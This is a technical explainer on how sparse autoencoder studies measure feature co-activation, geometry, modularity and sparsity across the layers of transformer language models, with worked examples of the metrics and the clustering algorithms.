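# How feature interactions change with depth in transformer language models, and what layer-by-layer sparse autoencoder studies show

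## What are features, and in what senses do they interact?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It converts the text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and many more in a large one. Each layer changes the numbers before the next layer uses them. Researchers who study what the network computes describe these numbers as mixtures of features. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a city, that the model is thought to represent. A sparse autoencoder, a much simpler network that researchers train on the numbers from one layer, gives an approximate inventory of the features at that layer. Inventories for every layer of several open models are now free to download, so researchers can compare how features relate to each other early in the stack, in the middle and near the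 end.

"Relate" is the awkward word. Studies of feature "interaction" measure at least four different things, and these need not change together with depth.

### The residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as adding to a running total. Each token position has its own total, a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which passes the stream at each position through a large set of neurons. Both blocks take their input from the stream through a linear map and add their output back to it. After the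 last layer, another linear map, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. The maps into and out of the stream are linear, so multiplying an early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the direct connection between the two, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights".

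The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has a stream of 768 dimensions. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

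### Superposition

In image models, some single neurons respond to one feature, such as a curve or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that this seems rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream has no neurons, and its individual coordinates are an even less natural place to look for features. One could rotate the stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so its coordinates carry no special meaning.

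The usual alternative is to treat a feature as a direction. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $w_i$, the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis claims that networks exploit this and represent more features than they have dimensions. The price is interference. Reading the vector along $w_i$ gives

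$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j ,$$

so every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$ leaks into the reading. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few of them are around to leak at any moment, and a nonlinear step can remove the small amounts that do.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

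Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, when perpendicular features are rotated away from the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore defines features as superposed when their directions overlap and some decoder of a specified kind can still recover each feature to a specified accuracy. The kind of decoder matters because, with two features stored in one dimension, a simple threshold decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

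### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody hands the researcher the directions $w_i$ for a real model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from activations alone. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

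$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction, and all the columns together form the dictionary. Training lowers a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) ,$$

where the first term penalises bad rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

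An L1 autoencoder uses the sum of the activations as $S$, which pushes weak activations to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets to zero any activation below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent, and its penalty is the number of latents that remain active. The choice affects comparisons across depth, because a TopK autoencoder with the same $K$ at every layer will show the same number of active latents at every layer, regardless of what the model is doing.

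Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the property that the model is supposed to represent. The distinction is worth keeping because a latent may have a neat description ("fires on names of bridges") and still, as Shi and colleagues point out, correspond to nothing the network uses.

### The public sets

Training an autoencoder for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, and for a while most work on modern models covered only one layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, but only on the residual stream halfway through the model. A comparison table in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoders as trained on a single layer too, five sixths of the way through. Autoencoders trained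 on only one layer of a model cannot show how its features change with depth.

Layer sweeps, which repeat one measurement at many or all layers of a model, instead rely on a few public sets of autoencoders. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024) released one autoencoder per layer, all with the same width and L1 coefficient. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope followed in the same year for larger open models from Google and Meta. The newest and broadest set is Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. Google DeepMind announced the set on 19 December 2025 in a separate publication, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

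| Set | Released by | Models and layers | Sites in each layer | Latents per autoencoder | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small residual set | Bloom | GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | Residual stream | About 25,000 | L1 |
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42), all layers; 27B, 3 of 46 layers | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream (27B: residual stream only) | About 16,000 to 1 million; not every width at every layer | JumpReLU |
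| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all 32 layers | The same three sites, plus transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK, with a fixed threshold after training |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, all layers | The same three sites, plus transcoders | 16,000 and 256,000 at every layer; up to 1 million at four layers | JumpReLU |

A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

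Although Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer, it offers its widest choice of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels at only four depths, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way up the model. A study that uses only those four has one early layer, two middle layers and one late layer, which is weak evidence for a claim about how interactions change with depth.

### Four kinds of interaction

In an invented example, a "Paris" latent is active when the text names the city, and a "capital city" latent is active when the text concerns a seat of government.

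Two latents may simply be active together. In "Paris is the capital of France", both might fire on the token "Paris", or one might fire there and the other a few words later. Researchers call this co-activation and measure it by running a large body of text through the model and counting how often it happens. Co-activation reflects the text and the dictionary as much as any mechanism in the model. Two latents can fire together on thousands of tokens because people write about the two subjects together. The autoencoder's training also affects the count. Bloom notes that an L1 penalty discourages latents from firing together, though such pairs can remain where they help reconstruct the activation.

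Separately, the decoder directions of "Paris" and "capital city" may overlap. Suppose the two directions have length one and a dot product of 0.3. When "Paris" is active at strength 10 and "capital city" is inactive, projecting the activation onto the "capital city" direction still gives 3. This is the interference in the superposition formula, and one can calculate it from the dictionary without running any text. A dot product of 0.3 could reflect either of two kinds of interference that *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes. Incidental interference occurs between features that rarely or never occur together and so can share a direction with little harm, while structural interference occurs between concepts that overlap because they are related.

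A latent at one layer can affect a latent at a later layer. Suppose a "Paris" latent is at layer 4 and a "capital city" latent is at layer 9. The "Paris" latent represents a certain amount of its decoder direction in the residual stream. Its direct effect on "capital city" is its activation times the dot product of that direction with the encoder weights for "capital city", which applies the idea of virtual weights to single latents. "Paris" can also affect "capital city" indirectly, through the attention and MLP blocks of the layers in between, where the model would look up the fact that Paris is a capital. To measure the total effect, researchers set the "Paris" latent to zero (an ablation) and measure how the activation of "capital city" changes.

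Persistence complicates this because the stream keeps what earlier layers put there. A "Paris" latent at layer 4 will usually appear to drive a "Paris" latent at layer 9 with no computation in between. McDougall and colleagues include two tools that help, transcoders and crosscoders. With attention patterns held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear, so one can trace it cleanly. Crosscoders reconstruct several layers at once, so a single latent can cover a feature that persists across those layers.

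Statisticians use "interaction" more strictly, to mean a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. Suppose an MLP neuron promotes the next token "France". It outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero if the input is lower, and the "Paris" and "capital city" latents each add 1 to that input. With both latents active, the neuron outputs 0.5. Ablating either one reduces the output to zero, a loss of 0.5. Ablating both also causes a loss of 0.5, although the separate losses sum to 1. If both latents raised the score for "France" directly, with no threshold, the loss from ablating both would equal the sum of the separate losses.

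Attention blocks also produce such effects. In the framework of Elhage and colleagues, the score that determines how much one token attends to another is a product of the two tokens' vectors with a weight matrix between them. When the vectors are written as sums of features, the score includes terms such as the value of "capital city" at one token times the value of "Paris" at the other, which are zero if either feature is absent.

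### Why a trend in one need not appear in another

Each of these relations could differ between early, middle and late layers (the first, second and last third of the stack). At some depths, fewer latents might fire at once, those that fire together might fall into sharper groups, the arrangement of directions might change, or latents might depend on one another more strongly. There is some reason to expect differences, because the features themselves seem to change with depth. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) plots two latents from Pythia-160m, a small open model. One, for visual-media terms, is strongest in early layers and then fades, while the other, for expressions of time, strengthens towards the top. Two hand-picked examples do not establish a pattern, and they concern what layers represent rather than how features interact.

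The overlap between features' directions can change even when how often the features fire together does not, although these two senses of interaction are the easiest to confuse. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features whose correlations run in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, an autoencoder with a threshold arranged the directions in a circle, so features that tend to occur together got overlapping directions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, it made every feature's direction perpendicular to the others. The co-occurrence statistics were the same in all three cases.

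They then repeated the experiment on Wikipedia text, with 10,000 common words as the features. At 1,000 hidden dimensions, "Christmas" lined up with "December", so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions, weaker at 800, and came back when the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These networks all have a single hidden layer, and none is a language model. But a transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, while the number of features it must hold may well vary. The pressure to fit features into a limited width, which altered the geometry in these experiments, could therefore plausibly differ with depth in a real model, even if the same features occur together at every layer.

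Co-activation is equally weak evidence of causation. Two latents at the same layer and token are computed from the same activation vector, so neither can cause the other to fire, even if they reliably fire together. A latent at an earlier layer may contribute to both.

Depth also affects the two causal relations regardless of what the model has learned. In a 12-layer model, a latent in layer 2 can influence ten later layers, while a latent in the last layer is followed only by a normalisation step and the unembedding. Because the unembedding is linear, the joint effects of last-layer latents on the next-token scores must be close to additive. Some decline towards the last layer is therefore built into any measure of downstream effect, but not into counts of co-activation or angles between decoder directions.

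## How are co-activation and modularity measured?

Co-activation counts avoid the built-in decline towards the last layer, but they depend heavily on the researcher's choices. The researcher chooses the text, decides when a latent counts as active, and sets the window within which two latents count as firing together. The researcher then turns the counts into a score for each pair, drops the weak scores and divides what remains into groups. Any of these steps can create a difference between layers that is not in the language model, so the researcher finally compares the result with a null model, a randomised version of the same data.

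### Counting pairs

Most latents fire rarely, so measuring co-activation requires a lot of text. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of documents, and compared latents in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs in all. With 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer. With 10 million tokens, the figure was still 86%. They settled on 10 million because going to 100 million changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average. But most of those correlations are close to zero, so the average change is a poor guide to the few pairs that matter. The subject matter of the text also affects the results, since latents for programming languages cannot form a group in a corpus without code.

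There is no standard rule for when a latent is active. In a study of Gemma 2 2B, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) counted a latent as active if its activation exceeded 1. Balcells and colleagues object to fixed cut-offs because the largest activation varies so much between latents that one might never reach the cut-off while another almost always exceeds it. They required at least 20% of the latent's own maximum, which makes the rule depend on a single extreme token. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used TopK autoencoders and counted the 32 latents the autoencoder keeps for each token. Its models, Geneformer and scGPT, are transformers trained on gene activity in single cells rather than on language, but the study covers every layer of both. A fixed cut-off is the riskiest choice for comparing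 depths, because if activations are larger at one layer, more latents will count as active there.

Some studies also exclude certain latents. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) covers only latents that fire rarely, although in its preliminary experiments, ablating the dense latents, which fire often, made the model's output incoherent. If one layer has more dense latents than another, this filter removes more of that layer's dictionary.

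Co-activation can be measured at a single token, as in the studies by Balcells and colleagues and by Kendiukhov, or over a longer stretch of text. Li and colleagues took up to four 256-token blocks from each of 50,000 documents and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. This method also includes pairs that fire a few words apart, as latents for "Paris" and "capital city" might.

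Longer windows also make every latent look more common. If a latent fires independently on 1% of tokens, it fires at least once in $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%, of 256-token blocks. For a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, the figure is 23%. Real latents tend to fire in bursts, which lowers both percentages, but the increase is large enough that one cannot compare a token-level result at one layer with a block-level result at another.

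### Turning counts into an affinity

Suppose the text has $N$ windows, latent $i$ fires in $n_i$ of them, latent $j$ in $n_j$, and both in $n_{ij}$. The raw count $n_{ij}$ favours latents that fire often, because they will often coincide even if they are unrelated. Researchers therefore convert the counts to an affinity, a score that accounts for how often each latent fires.

Jaccard similarity is the number of windows in which both latents fire, divided by the number in which at least one does:

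$$J = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}} .$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros:

$$\phi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i n_j (N - n_i)(N - n_j)}} .$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed count with the count expected if the two latents fired independently, which is $n_i n_j / N$. It is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N n_{ij}}{n_i n_j} .$$

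At a PMI of 1 bit, the latents coincide twice as often as chance predicts, and at 2 bits, four times as often. Here are four invented pairs, each counted over 10,000 tokens:

| Pair | First latent fires | Second latent fires | Both fire | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Phi | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| Common | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
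| Dense and unrelated | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Nested | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

In both the rare pair and the common pair, when one latent fires, the other also fires half the time. The pairs differ only in that the common latents fire ten times as often. Compared with the rare pair, the common pair has the same Jaccard, a slightly lower phi, and less than half the PMI. If latents fired ten times as often at one layer as at another but were otherwise related in the same way, a study using PMI would report much weaker co-activation at the layer where they fire more often, while a study using Jaccard would report no difference.

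Jaccard has the opposite weakness. The two dense latents in the table fire independently, yet they also score 0.33, because latents that each fire on half of all tokens often overlap by chance. Phi and PMI are both zero for this pair.

PMI is also unreliable for very rare latents. Two latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 should fire together an average of 0.1 times in 10 million tokens if they are independent. A single coincidence therefore gives a PMI of 3.3 bits, the same PMI as the nested pair has with 100 coincidences.

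In the nested pair, one latent never fires without the other, as might happen with "Paris" and a broader latent for cities. None of the three measures shows this, because each treats the two latents alike. A phi of 0.30 is the highest possible for latents with those frequencies, since phi can reach 1 only when both fire equally often.

Balcells and colleagues use two directional measures for latents in adjacent layers. Necessity is the share of tokens activating the downstream latent that also activate the upstream one. Sufficiency is the share of tokens activating the upstream latent that also activate the downstream one. If the broad latent in the nested pair is upstream, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.1. Either measure can be high just because one of the latents fires often. For example, an upstream latent that fires on 90% of tokens will have a necessity of about 0.9 for any unrelated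 downstream latent.

The necessity and sufficiency measures are only conditional frequencies, although their names suggest causation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use the same two terms for ablation tests on groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A group is necessary if setting its neurons to zero changes the next-token prediction a lot. It is sufficient if the prediction is preserved when the researchers ablate the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

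Li and colleagues also tried three simpler scores. The Dice coefficient, $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$, always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides $n_{ij}$ by the smaller of $n_i$ and $n_j$, so the nested pair scores 1. Simple matching is the share of windows in which both latents fire or neither does. It gives 0.99 for the rare pair and would still give 0.98 if those two latents never fired together, so it is nearly useless for sparse latents. Of the five co-occurrence measures, phi produced the groups that best matched the arrangement of decoder directions, although all five produced a group for code and mathematics.

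*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a normalised form of mutual information. This measure averages over all four combinations of firing and not firing, then divides by the geometric mean of the two latents' entropies (how unpredictable each one's firing is). It gives 0.32 for the rare pair and 0.19 for the common pair, so density affects it as well. Mutual information also rises when latents fire together less often than chance, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean they fire together.

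### From affinities to a graph

A co-activation graph has one node per latent and an edge for each pair whose affinity is high enough. Balcells and colleagues set every similarity below 0.1 to zero. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps the top 1% of pairs. Kendiukhov keeps a pair if randomly permuted data would produce a PMI that high with a probability below 0.001. The 4,608 latents form about 10.6 million pairs, so about 10,000 would pass this test by chance. Kendiukhov's graphs have between 328,000 and 446,000 edges, depending on the layer, so chance could account for 2 or 3% of them.

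Keeping the top 1% of pairs gives every layer the same number of edges, if the dictionaries are the same size, and hides any overall change in how much latents co-activate. A fixed cut-off preserves that change, but the layers' graphs can then differ in density, which affects how well they divide into groups.

Shilov and colleagues built a graph of neurons across many layers. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the predicted next token and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then counted how often both neurons in a pair were kept for the same prompt and converted the count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the count expected from the neurons' individual frequencies. They connected a pair only if its count was at least 5 and its z-score was at least 8.

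A z-score measures how unlikely a coincidence is, not how strong the association is. When it is calculated by shuffling the firings at random, it equals $\phi\sqrt{N-1}$, where $\phi$ is the strength of the association and $N$ is the number of prompts. With 10 million prompts, a z-score of 8 corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.0025. The minimum count also matters for very rare neurons, but among common ones a very weak tendency to fire together would be enough for an edge. The researchers left out the last two of the model's 32 layers because the important neurons there were less sparse and made the groups noisier. That is reasonable for finding groups, but it removes part of the late layers from any comparison across depth.

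The cut-off can also remove a whole type of group. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which a parent latent co-occurs with all its children, while the children rarely co-occur with one another. If the parent fires 1,000 times and each child fires 100 times, always with the parent, the Jaccard similarity of each parent–child pair is 0.10. A cut-off slightly above 0.10 would remove the family from the graph.

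### Modularity

Once there is a graph, modularity ($Q$) scores a proposed division of it into groups. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weighted form, which one can write as a sum over the groups:

$$Q = \sum_{g} \left[ \frac{W_g}{W} - \left( \frac{K_g}{2W} \right)^2 \right] .$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of all edges, $W_g$ is the weight of the edges inside group $g$, and $K_g$ is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, or the number of edges if every weight is 1. The squared term is the share of edge weight expected inside the group if the edges were rewired at random while every node kept its degree. $Q$ is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected there by chance.

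Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are seven edges, so $W = 7$. Each triangle contains three of them, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7, half of the graph's total of 14. If each triangle is a group,

$$Q = 2 \left[ \frac{3}{7} - \left( \frac{7}{14} \right)^2 \right] = 0.357 .$$

Putting all six nodes in one group gives exactly 0, and leaving each node on its own gives −0.17.

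The highest possible $Q$ depends on the number of groups. With $k$ groups of equal weight and no edges between them, $Q$ is $1 - 1/k$, so two perfectly separate groups score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. A layer with ten loosely separated groups can therefore have a higher $Q$ than a layer with two clearly separated ones.

### Louvain, Leiden and the resolution parameter

A graph of thousands of latents has too many possible divisions to check each one, so the Louvain algorithm searches for a good division incrementally. It starts with every node in its own group. It then takes the nodes one at a time in random order and moves each to the neighbouring group that increases $Q$ most, or leaves it in place if no move increases $Q$. It repeats these passes until no node moves, then collapses each group into a single node, adds up the edge weights, and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph.

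At the start, a node at one end of the edge connecting the two triangles would raise $Q$ by 0.082 by joining a neighbour in its own triangle, or by 0.051 by joining the node at the other end of the edge. It therefore joins the first. Once each triangle has become one group, merging the two would lower $Q$ by 0.357, so the search ends.

The Louvain algorithm sometimes produces a disconnected group. This can happen when a node that links two parts of a group moves to another group, and the algorithm then collapses the two parts into a single node that later passes cannot split. The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step before each collapse. Within each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those that are well connected to one another. It then collapses each of these smaller groups, rather than the whole group, into a node, so every group it returns is connected.

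Neither algorithm is certain to find the highest $Q$, and the random order can change the result. Wang ran Louvain ten times on a graph of GPT-2 small's attention heads, with edges based on the model's weights rather than co-activation. $Q$ ranged only from 0.264 to 0.285, but the groupings varied more. Their agreement with the first run averaged 0.84 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement, and the lowest score was 0.67.

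Both algorithms accept a resolution parameter, $\gamma$, which multiplies the chance term in $Q$. Raising $\gamma$ penalizes large groups more heavily, so the best division can change even when the graph does not. For the two triangles, the best division is a single group when $\gamma$ is below 0.29, the two triangles when it is between 0.29 and 2.33, and four groups when it is just above 2.33, because each end of the connecting edge then splits from its triangle.

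Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at six resolutions and pooled the results, reasoning that no single resolution suits every mechanism. They also replaced modularity with the Constant Potts Model, which subtracts the same constant $\gamma$ for every pair within a group instead of an amount based on degree. This model doesn't correct for popular neurons, but their z-scores already do. Their $\gamma$ values range from 32 to 1,024 because $\gamma$ is on the same scale as the z-scores.

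Li and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method uses the leading eigenvectors of the affinity matrix to place latents with high affinities near one another, and then divides them into a number of groups that the researcher chooses. It therefore cannot show that one layer has more groups than another.

### Why structureless graphs score above zero

The chance term in $Q$ is right on average for a division fixed in advance. Louvain and Leiden instead search for the division that maximizes $Q$, so they find the clumps that exist by accident in any given random graph.

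A ring shows how far this can go. Join twelve nodes in a circle, so that every node has two neighbours and no part of the graph differs from any other. Cutting the circle into four arcs of three nodes gives

$$Q = 4 \left[ \frac{2}{12} - \left( \frac{6}{24} \right)^2 \right] = 0.417 ,$$

which is higher than the score for the two triangles. Random graphs with few edges per node also reach high values, and the values fall as edges become more plentiful. A layer with a sparser co-activation graph can therefore have a higher $Q$ for that reason alone.

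The remedy is to run the same algorithm on many randomised graphs and measure how far the real $Q$ lies above theirs. Rewiring the edges while keeping each node's degree tests only the grouping step. For a more thorough null model, one can shuffle each latent's firings across tokens, keeping its frequency, and then repeat the whole procedure, including the affinity calculation and the cut-off. Shuffling single tokens also destroys bursts of firing, so a null model for block-level counts should shuffle whole blocks.

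Wang's main partition of the attention heads has $Q = 0.283$. This value does not by itself establish that the heads form groups, because Wang reports how $Q$ varies over ten runs but gives no score for rewired graphs. An ablation provides better evidence. When Wang froze the outputs of one group of 30 heads at their average values, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to benefit from a repeated passage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

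Kendiukhov found between 6 and 12 modules per layer in Geneformer and took the peak of 12, at layer 5, as a possible sign of greater compartmentalisation. The tables don't include $Q$, and the number of modules doesn't show how separate they are. A graph can split into many modules with many connections between them, or into two with almost none. The count also depends on the algorithm's resolution, here 1.0, and on any minimum module size. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, for example, reports 814 groups after discarding those with fewer than four latents.

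The modules have recognisable biological themes, such as the cell cycle and the immune response, which is evidence that they are not trivial. Kendiukhov's argument that random co-activation would give an undifferentiated graph is weaker, because Leiden would divide that graph into modules as well. The modules' coverage of at least 96% of the latents in use is also unsurprising, because Leiden assigns every node to a group.

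### Comparing two groupings

Sometimes the question is whether two groupings of the same latents agree. Li and colleagues grouped latents once by co-occurrence and once by decoder direction, and compared the results with adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, $I(U,V)$, measures how much knowing a latent's group in division $U$ reduces uncertainty about its group in division $V$. Even random groupings share a little information, and more so when the groups are many and small. AMI subtracts the expected amount, $E[I]$, and rescales:

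$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U,V) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(U) + H(V)] - E[I]} ,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a grouping. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones average 0.

Suppose $U$ puts each of the two triangles in its own group and $V$ swaps one node from each, so four of the six nodes stay in their original group. The two groupings have 0.08 bits of mutual information, less than the average of 0.17 bits for random divisions of six nodes into threes. Since each grouping has an entropy of 1 bit, the AMI is $(0.08 - 0.17)/(1 - 0.17)$, or about −0.11.

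For their null model, Li and colleagues shuffled the group labels from the decoder directions and recalculated the AMI. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled values. This rules out coincidence, but the AMI itself is the measure of how closely the groupings match, because with 16,000 latents even a loose match would be many standard deviations from chance.

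AMI can only compare two groupings of the same items. It can compare groups based on co-occurrence with groups based on direction within layer 3 or within layer 9, but it cannot compare the groups at layer 3 with those at layer 9, because the two layers' dictionaries contain different latents.

### Reading a difference between layers

When one of these measures is higher at one depth than at another, there is usually more than one explanation.

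| Measure | What a higher value at one layer suggests | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | Pairs share more of their firing | Denser latents |
| Phi | Firing is more strongly correlated | Latents with more equal frequencies |
| PMI | Pairs exceed chance by a larger factor | Rarer latents, or too little text |
| Necessity | Downstream latents seldom fire without the upstream one | Denser upstream latents |
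| Sufficiency | Upstream latents seldom fire without the downstream one | Denser downstream latents |
| Modularity | More edge weight lies inside groups than degrees predict | Fewer edges, or more groups |
| Number of modules | The algorithm found more pieces | A higher resolution, or small fragments |
| AMI | Two groupings of that layer's latents agree more closely | A different choice of how many groups to make |

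A convincing layer sweep would use the same text, window and rule for deciding when a latent is active at every layer, and would compare latents that activate with similar frequency. It would also report each layer's score alongside the score for shuffled data from that layer.

Comparing against shuffled data does not correct for effects of the autoencoder itself. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B were independent and that the clusters among the rest shrank as the dictionary grew, so comparisons between layers need dictionaries of the same size. Even then, latent co-activation may not reflect how often features occur together. In a toy model in *Broken Latents*, feature A was present whenever feature B was, but the autoencoder learned a latent for A that fired only when A was present without B. Counting when the latents fired would have suggested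 that the two features never occurred together.

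## Are fewer features active at once in early, middle or late layers?

L0, the average number of latents active on a token, is an obvious but imperfect measure for comparing layers because it depends heavily on how the researcher trains the autoencoder, and some training methods fix it in advance.

### Why L0 alone cannot answer the question

He and colleagues set $K$ to 50 at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and they chose the threshold that replaces the TopK rule after training so that the average stays at 50. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU autoencoders, which could in principle settle at any L0, but their training penalises the distance between the number of active latents, $\|f(x)\|_0$, and a target $L^*$:

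$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L^*\right)^2 .$$

For the autoencoders that cover every layer, the targets are 10 and 100. L0 is therefore nearly flat across depth in both sets.

The number of active latents also depends on the type of autoencoder. At layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, the L1 autoencoders that He and colleagues trained for comparison had about 150 latents active per token. Their TopK autoencoders reconstructed the same activations at least as well with 50.

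Lieberum and colleagues instead chose the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ and did not fix L0, so L0 could differ between layers. They first rescaled the activations to a common size, because the same $\lambda$ would otherwise be a much weaker penalty at layers with large activations. Even then, a lower L0 at one layer may only mean that the autoencoder there reconstructs the activations less accurately.

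There are two common measures of how much an autoencoder misses. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares its squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2} .$$

The other measure is added language-model loss. The researcher replaces the real activation with the reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and records how much worse its next-token predictions get.

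A fair comparison needs several autoencoders at each layer, trained with different sparsity penalties $\lambda$, so that one can plot error against L0 and compare whole curves. For example, layer 3 might need 20 active latents to leave 30% of the variance unexplained and 80 to leave 15%, while layer 12 needs 40 and 160. Layer 12 would then need twice as many latents at either level of accuracy, and this result would not depend on the choice of $\lambda$. If the curves crossed, which layer needed fewer latents would depend on the level of accuracy chosen.

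The dictionaries must again be the same size, this time because a wider one reaches a lower error at the same L0. The texts must also be the same length. The autoencoders that He and colleagues trained on 1,024-token texts averaged 55 active latents instead of 50 on documents of 8,192 tokens.

FVU is also an imperfect measure for comparing layers. If a single direction accounts for half of the variance at some layer, one or two latents can bring the FVU down to 0.5, and that layer will look sparse no matter how many features make up the other half.

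### Neurons and small encoder models

Some of the earlier evidence concerns MLP neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that early layers represent many features through sparse combinations of neurons, while middle layers have some neurons that seem dedicated to a single higher-level feature. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found that the early part of the network was sparse in Meta's OPT language models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Since many neurons are polysemantic, though, these results do not show how many features were active.

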